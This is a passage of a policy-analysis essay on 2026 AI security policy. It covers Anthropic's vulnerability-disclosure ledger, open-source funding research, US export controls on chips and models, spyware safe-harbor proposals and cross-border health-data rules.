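The ledger's count of fixes is probably too low. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But even the highest count, 629 patches, supports Brackett. If all of them were for the 1,596 flaws in her article, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no confirmed patch more than four months later. A better measure would count how many of each month's reports maintainers had fixed after 90 days. Anthropic could publish that count without naming any projects.

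Some of Garrity's other criticisms are weaker. He compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of those, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, partly because the ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates. But a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else also found, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the percentage covers only the 6,376 findings that outside reviewers had checked. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

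The results from curl are harder to dismiss. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine, according to VulnCheck. One project can't establish the overall rate, and a reviewer may call something a vulnerability that a maintainer considers an ordinary bug. But maintainers have to deal with the reports, and they tend to rate flaws as less severe. In September, Garrity found that where the ledger had ratings from both, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. He could make that comparison only because Anthropic had published both ratings, which is a good argument for Brackett's first principle.

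### What Anthropic has done since

By October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 findings, and people had reviewed only about 6,000. On October 8 it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. The reports reach maintainers sooner because no human at Anthropic checks them first. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to Poireault. Anthropic shows restraint by asking for consent, but maintainers now have to do the sorting that outside firms used to do for them. Garrity makes the same complaint. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment before his article appeared.

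In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The ledger supports that reasoning, since duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteers any more time, and if a project misses it, attackers could learn from the publication about a flaw that users can't yet patch.

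In May, a few weeks before Brackett's article appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports. The partnership is closer to what she asked for, though its value depends on whether money and staff make projects safer.

### Does paying for open source make it safer?

Brackett had already studied that question with John Speed Meyers and Stewart Scott in *O$$ security*, which the Atlantic Council published in April 2024. They took the 1,000 most popular packages from each of two large collections of open-source code, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. They then used a tool called funder-finder to check the packages for signs of six kinds of funding, including GitHub Sponsors, Open Collective and Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers.

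They measured security with OpenSSF's Scorecard, which automatically rates a project's practices from zero to ten. It checks, for example, whether someone reviews code before it is added to the project, whether releases have a cryptographic signature and whether known flaws have been fixed.

Among Python projects, every kind of funding was associated with better scores. Projects funded through Tidelift, Open Collective or GitHub's sponsorship of organizations scored about a point or more higher on average than unfunded ones. Among npm projects, only Open Collective and GitHub's sponsorship of organizations were associated with a better overall score. Projects with several funders also tended to score better. The three researchers said that more money "kind of" leads to better security.

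They were right to be cautious, because well-run projects may be better at attracting money, and data from a single point in time can't show whether the funding or the good practices came first. Tidelift also requires projects to have a security policy, which raises a project's Scorecard score, so part of the link between funding and scores comes from the funder's own rules. Tidelift's own study followed 26 projects for twenty months and found that their scores rose while those of other projects stayed flat or fell, but Tidelift had paid the maintainers of those 26 projects specifically to improve their scores. A trial that gave money to projects at random would be much more convincing, though expensive and hard to organize.

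The study has two further limits as a guide to the new grants. It recorded whether a project had funding but not how much, so it can't show how much difference more money makes. And Scorecard measures good security habits, which may not prevent break-ins. Alpha-Omega says it now has proof that paying people improves security, but it helps hand out the grants. The sum is also small for the job. Spread over Anthropic's 37,966 findings alone, $12.5 million comes to about $330 each, roughly a sixth of what it cost to have Mythos Preview write one exploit.

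Other remedies would reduce the number of flaws that developers introduce. In her June 2026 brief for the Council's AI commission, Brackett recommends that the US government encourage developers of critical AI infrastructure to move to memory-safe programming languages such as Rust, and pay for tools that ease the change. These languages prevent a common kind of mistake in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Roberts recommends them too, especially for operating systems and firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware, because many spyware exploits depend on such mistakes. The change would help even if AI kept getting better at finding flaws, but someone has to rewrite the old code, and it would not stop an attacker who steals a maintainer's password.

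Brackett's brief also calls for federal money for independent security audits of critical open-source packages. Audits alone made more sense when flaws were hard to find. Maintainers now have thousands of reports waiting, and an audit that only finds more flaws would add to the backlog, so the money should also pay for fixes.

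## What rules does it want from the United States and its allies?

In her June 2026 brief, Brackett asked the US government for much more than audits of open-source code. She thinks new protections for AI will achieve little unless the government also repairs the agencies that handle ordinary cyber defense, because AI systems run on the same software and clouds as other computer systems. Other Initiative authors have made proposals on export controls, spyware and health data.

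### Repairing the agencies

As in her work on cloud flaws, Brackett wants Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, fund the National Vulnerability Database and replace the Cyber Safety Review Board. In the brief, she asks for the renewal to be permanent and for CISA to get the staff and legal authority it needs. The only new institution she proposes is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had already recommended. Competing companies in other industries already use such centers to exchange warnings about attacks.

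She would leave general cybersecurity to the established agencies and give AI-specific problems to specialists such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. She fears that otherwise a small body set up to study AI could end up responsible for the security of all software.

The White House took a different approach the next day, June 2, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI that directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding, confirming and fixing software flaws. Brackett called this "puzzling" in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), a round-up of expert comment. An inspector general had just reported that the existing database suffered from overlapping mandates and too little money. CISA and NIST were already duplicating each other's work on its entries. Brackett expected a third agency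 to add to the confusion unless the first two got more resources and a clearer division of labor.

The same complaint applies, less strongly, to her own proposal, since an AI center would be one more organization for companies to deal with. Its job would be different, though, because its members would share warnings instead of cataloging flaws. But her brief is much clearer about funding than about which agency should do what, and funding alone won't end the duplication that the inspector general found.

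### A voluntary review of new models

The order also created a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", a category of highly capable AI. It asks companies to let the government examine these models for cybersecurity risks up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. The National Security Agency is to develop classified tests of what the models can do.

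Bansal wrote in the Atlantic Council round-up that the order could mark a shift from "AI innovation at all costs" to "AI innovation with caution". She thought the administration was right to begin with cyber risks, which are immediate, and that it seemed to accept that only regulation could reduce some dangers. That reading is generous, because companies can ignore the order. Bansal did acknowledge that much was still undecided, including which capabilities would trigger a review and what would happen if officials found a serious risk.

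Roberts expected the order to hurt ransomware gangs first, because they depend on easy victims and slow repairs, and the order directs help to places such as rural hospitals and community banks. She expected much less effect on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, which don't depend on easy victims in the same way and can use open models. She thought the classified tests would give the United States an intelligence advantage in the longer run by showing how far each model could go in an attack. That advantage depends on companies submitting their models, and the United States would learn little about foreign models that never go through the process.

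### Chips

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI applied to chips and the machines that make them, but not to the models themselves. Brackett thinks these controls have slowed China without crippling it. Smuggling continues, enforcement is difficult, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have kept growing. She wants the government to keep the controls, treat them as one part of industrial policy, and set them so that they hold back adversaries without ruining American companies' business or alienating allies.

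That policy would also include longer-lasting subsidies for making chips in the United States. Brackett singles out advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips into a working unit, as a bottleneck. She also thinks policymakers have focused too much on the fastest AI chips and too little on field-programmable gate arrays, which customers can reconfigure after buying them. Defense systems, telephone networks and some systems that run AI models use these arrays. The arrays rely on older manufacturing methods, in which China has used state money to build a great deal of capacity.

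Brackett's goals conflict. In early 2026, the US government approved licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The sales would earn money for an American company but could also give Chinese developers better hardware. Brackett describes the argument over that decision but doesn't take a side, although a policy of calibration should give an answer in this kind of case. Her brief was part of the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), a report by a commission that includes people from Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

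Some critics think the controls have backfired. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that three years of restrictions pushed China to build cheaper, open models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Usage share measures popularity, which depends heavily on price, so it can't show how good Chinese models would have been if their developers had been free to buy any chip. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Beijing discouraged its own labs from buying the H200 in order to build demand for Chinese chips, which suggests that the approval mattered less than either side in Washington assumed.

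### The Fable 5 directive

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that keep the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model.

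Commerce soon lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then, foreign developers had taken advantage of the episode. The Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the directive and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its model as free of export-control risk.

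Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as the market's response to the directive. But developers can't train a large model overnight, so the directive could only have affected the timing and the advertising. Their broader point is stronger. A foreign bank or ministry that builds its work around an American model now knows that the US government can cut off its access without warning, and it may choose a less capable model that it can run itself.

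They also argue that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out many of the labs' own engineers, since up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. The ban would affect a smaller share than that, because many foreign-born engineers have become US citizens, but losing far fewer than 70% would still disrupt a lab's work.

In response to the episode, a commentary in War on the Rocks called for a permanent federal institution, insulated from industry and politicians, that would put every developer's models through the same process. Brackett had instead asked for stronger existing agencies, and neither CISA nor the vulnerability database was designed to decide who may use a model.

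### Can spyware controls serve as a guide?

*Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (Roberts, 2026) appeared three weeks after Anthropic restored access and examines who is really using American models. After the directive, the government went back to letting each company decide which customers were too risky. Roberts cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the restrictions did not cover the subsidiaries.

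She connects this to distillation, the practice of training a rival model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had distilled Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges, using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. AI companies guard against distillation in different ways. Google allows service in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its rules, and Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong.

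Roberts sees the same pattern in spyware. Dozens of countries coordinate export controls on arms and goods with military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and they added spyware to their list in 2013. Some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so vendors moved. When export controls restricted the Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, it set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

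She therefore wants governments to regulate the whole market instead of a list of names. AI resellers and business customers would have to disclose who ultimately owns them. Officials would track officers and owners of restricted companies who move to new ones, and the Treasury would screen American investment in offensive AI abroad. Allies would need similar measures, since rules that bind only American labs achieve little if Chinese labs can fill the gap. Roberts would keep export controls on models, while Graylin and Rosenwasser would leave models open to the world and regulate them at home.

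The Initiative's earlier research supports her claim that lists of names go out of date. *404 Accountability not found* (Brackett and Roberts, 2025) reports that the spyware vendor Candiru changed its name four times between 2016 and 2020. In a lawsuit against NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, a witness from a related company said there was no practical difference between its employees and NSO's.

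This evidence shows that vendors dodge controls, but the controls may still reduce their sales. A list of relocations can't show how much more spyware the vendors would have sold without the rules. The evidence from the Intellexa Consortium, another group of vendors, is mixed. Researchers exposed its servers several times from 2023, and the US Treasury sanctioned some of its members in 2024. The exposure forced it to take servers down and made it harder to infect phones, but it rebuilt quickly and was still operating in 2025.

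A larger weakness in the comparison is that spyware sellers move abroad to escape the rules, whereas the main sellers of the most capable American models are a few big companies that can't easily leave. Their customers are the ones who hide, and a government can require these known companies to check them. That makes AI somewhat easier to control than spyware.

Roberts's proposal would close the Singapore loophole, because its checks work for a subsidiary that signs a contract under its own name. It would do much less about distillation, because someone who opens 25,000 fake accounts will also lie on an ownership form. A lab has to catch that person by watching for suspicious patterns of use. The proposal would do nothing about open models, which anyone can download. Hostile states can already get capable AI that way, as Roberts noted in June.

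By the time she wrote, the US government was also moving toward punishment. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions, amid speculation that Moonshot had used American companies' technology to train its Kimi K3 model.

The need for allied and Chinese cooperation came up again in September, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments as part of a proposed AI slowdown. The Initiative's list of publications for that month has only one item on the subject, a Council-wide round-up titled *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 2026). Roberts's warning about restrictions that bind only American labs would also apply to a slowdown, though a company might still think it worth slowing down to make its own models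 safer. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the doomsday warnings and defended his policy by pointing to competition with China. June's directive and September's defense of light regulation make it hard to see the steady turn toward caution that Bansal had hoped for.

### A legal shield for companies that fight spyware

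Export controls are meant to stop spyware vendors from selling. In September 2025, Brackett and Roberts proposed a safe harbor, a law that protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets set standards. The proposal is meant to make phones and messaging apps harder to attack and to help victims find out who attacked them.

Victims have had little success in court. When the two wrote, no victim's case against a spyware vendor in the United States or Britain had reached a final resolution. Many victims never learn that their phone is infected. Those who do may be unable to identify the vendor behind a string of shell companies, or to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction. A US appeals court dismissed a suit by the widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Washington Post journalist, for lack of jurisdiction over NSO Group in Virginia.

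Technology companies have done slightly better, but their lawsuits have been slow and risky. WhatsApp sued NSO Group in October 2019 and won a jury award of $167 million in May 2025, but the litigation was still going on that September. Apple dropped its own case in 2024 because it feared the trial would reveal how it detects spyware.

To earn the shield, a company would have to do four things:

- detect spyware, warn the users whom it targets, and put them in touch with organizations that can help
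- share what it learns with researchers such as Citizen Lab and Amnesty International, while protecting users' privacy
- offer stronger security settings for people at high risk, such as Apple's Lockdown Mode, which turns off some features of a phone to make it harder to infect
- fix the flaws that spyware uses quickly, though not so quickly that the repair fails

The law would cover mobile operating systems, messaging platforms and the companies that help run or secure them. It would apply only to harm from spyware, so a company that lost customer data in an ordinary breach would get no protection. An independent regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, with technical advice from CISA, would certify that a company met the standards, so judges would not have to decide whether its warnings or repairs were good enough. The regulator could also update the standards without a new law.

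Each duty addresses one of the victims' problems. Apple or WhatsApp can warn people that someone has targeted them, and their warning is more believable than a message from a stranger. Shared evidence helps researchers connect an infection to a vendor, and a patch makes the vendor's expensive exploit useless. Brackett and Roberts think companies deserve protection in return because even careful companies can't stop every attack by a well-funded government.

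The duties are sensible, but the reward, protection from lawsuits, may be too small to change anyone's behavior, because American law rarely lets customers sue over insecure software. Courts tend not to treat software as a product, and another rule blocks many claims for purely financial losses. The protection would be worth far more under a proposal by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US advisory body, to let users sue companies that fail to patch a known flaw within ninety days. Brackett and Roberts present their safe harbor as workable with or without such a law, but it would probably need one.

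The proposal could also reward companies for what they already do. Apple, Google and Meta have all sent spyware warnings, and Apple has offered Lockdown Mode since 2022. Victims would lose a possible claim against the companies and gain no compensation. Lawmakers could answer both objections by setting the standards above current practice, so that companies would have to improve to qualify. AI that finds flaws more cheaply would make the duty to patch both harder to meet and more valuable.

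### Health data under three sets of rules

Differences between countries' rules help spyware vendors but mostly hinder companies that want to train a medical AI on data from patients in several countries. The Initiative's 2026 series on health data, part of Bansal's Data Rules project, covers this obstacle in the European Union, the United States and China.

European rules were still changing when Scott (2026) described them in April in *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework*. Proposals tied to the EU's push for competitiveness needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, and he expected talks to last into late summer. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since July 27, has since postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Scott was more concerned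 about whether data could keep flowing between Europe and the United States. European governments increasingly want control over their own digital systems, and he saw no clear short-term path to an agreement.

The United States has a less settled system. *The US AI health data collision* (Sherman, 2026) identifies three likely forces behind its policy on sending health data abroad: possible disruption to the EU's adequacy decisions, national security worries, especially about China, and talk of an AI arms race from government and industry. In an adequacy decision, the EU accepts another country's privacy protections as good enough for personal data to flow there. The three forces don't all favor the same policy, since a privacy law that reassured Europe might look like a handicap in an arms race.

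Thibaut (2026) writes in *Balancing openness and control* that China lets companies use a great deal of health data inside the country and permits some foreign partnerships. But it tightly controls genomic and other sensitive data, and its limits on transfers make it hard to combine Chinese records with those from elsewhere. Thibaut calls uncertainty a defining feature of the system, particularly for large firms. Thibaut works at the DFRLab, not the Initiative, according to the Atlantic Council's *Health data and AI at scale*.

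Suppose a drug company wants to train one model on patient records from Germany, the United States and China. It might be able to use the Chinese records inside China through a local partner, but it couldn't count on exporting them. It could lose the right to bring the German records to the United States if the EU stopped accepting American protections. The US government might also object to sharing the American records, or the finished model, with the Chinese partner. The company could train a separate model in each country and combine only the weights, but new rules could restrict those too. Sherman warns that changes in US policy could affect all seven components of the data supply chain he describes, including weights and APIs.

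Sherman published *AI data under the microscope* on September 22. According to the Atlantic Council, the report examines how health and drug companies use those seven components and how the patchwork of national rules affects their ability to innovate responsibly.

Brackett says the United States can't and shouldn't copy China's centralized collection of data. She says it should instead use its private companies, its well-organized federal datasets and the trust that strong privacy protections earn abroad. She also suggests studying a platform through which government and business could exchange data for AI development, and investing in techniques that let developers use data without exposing it.

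Brackett's plan is weakest where it relies on European trust in American privacy protections. Scott's doubts about transatlantic data flows suggest that Europe has less of that trust than the plan requires. A stronger federal privacy law would help, but its supporters would have to overcome the same arms-race argument that Sherman found behind US policy.
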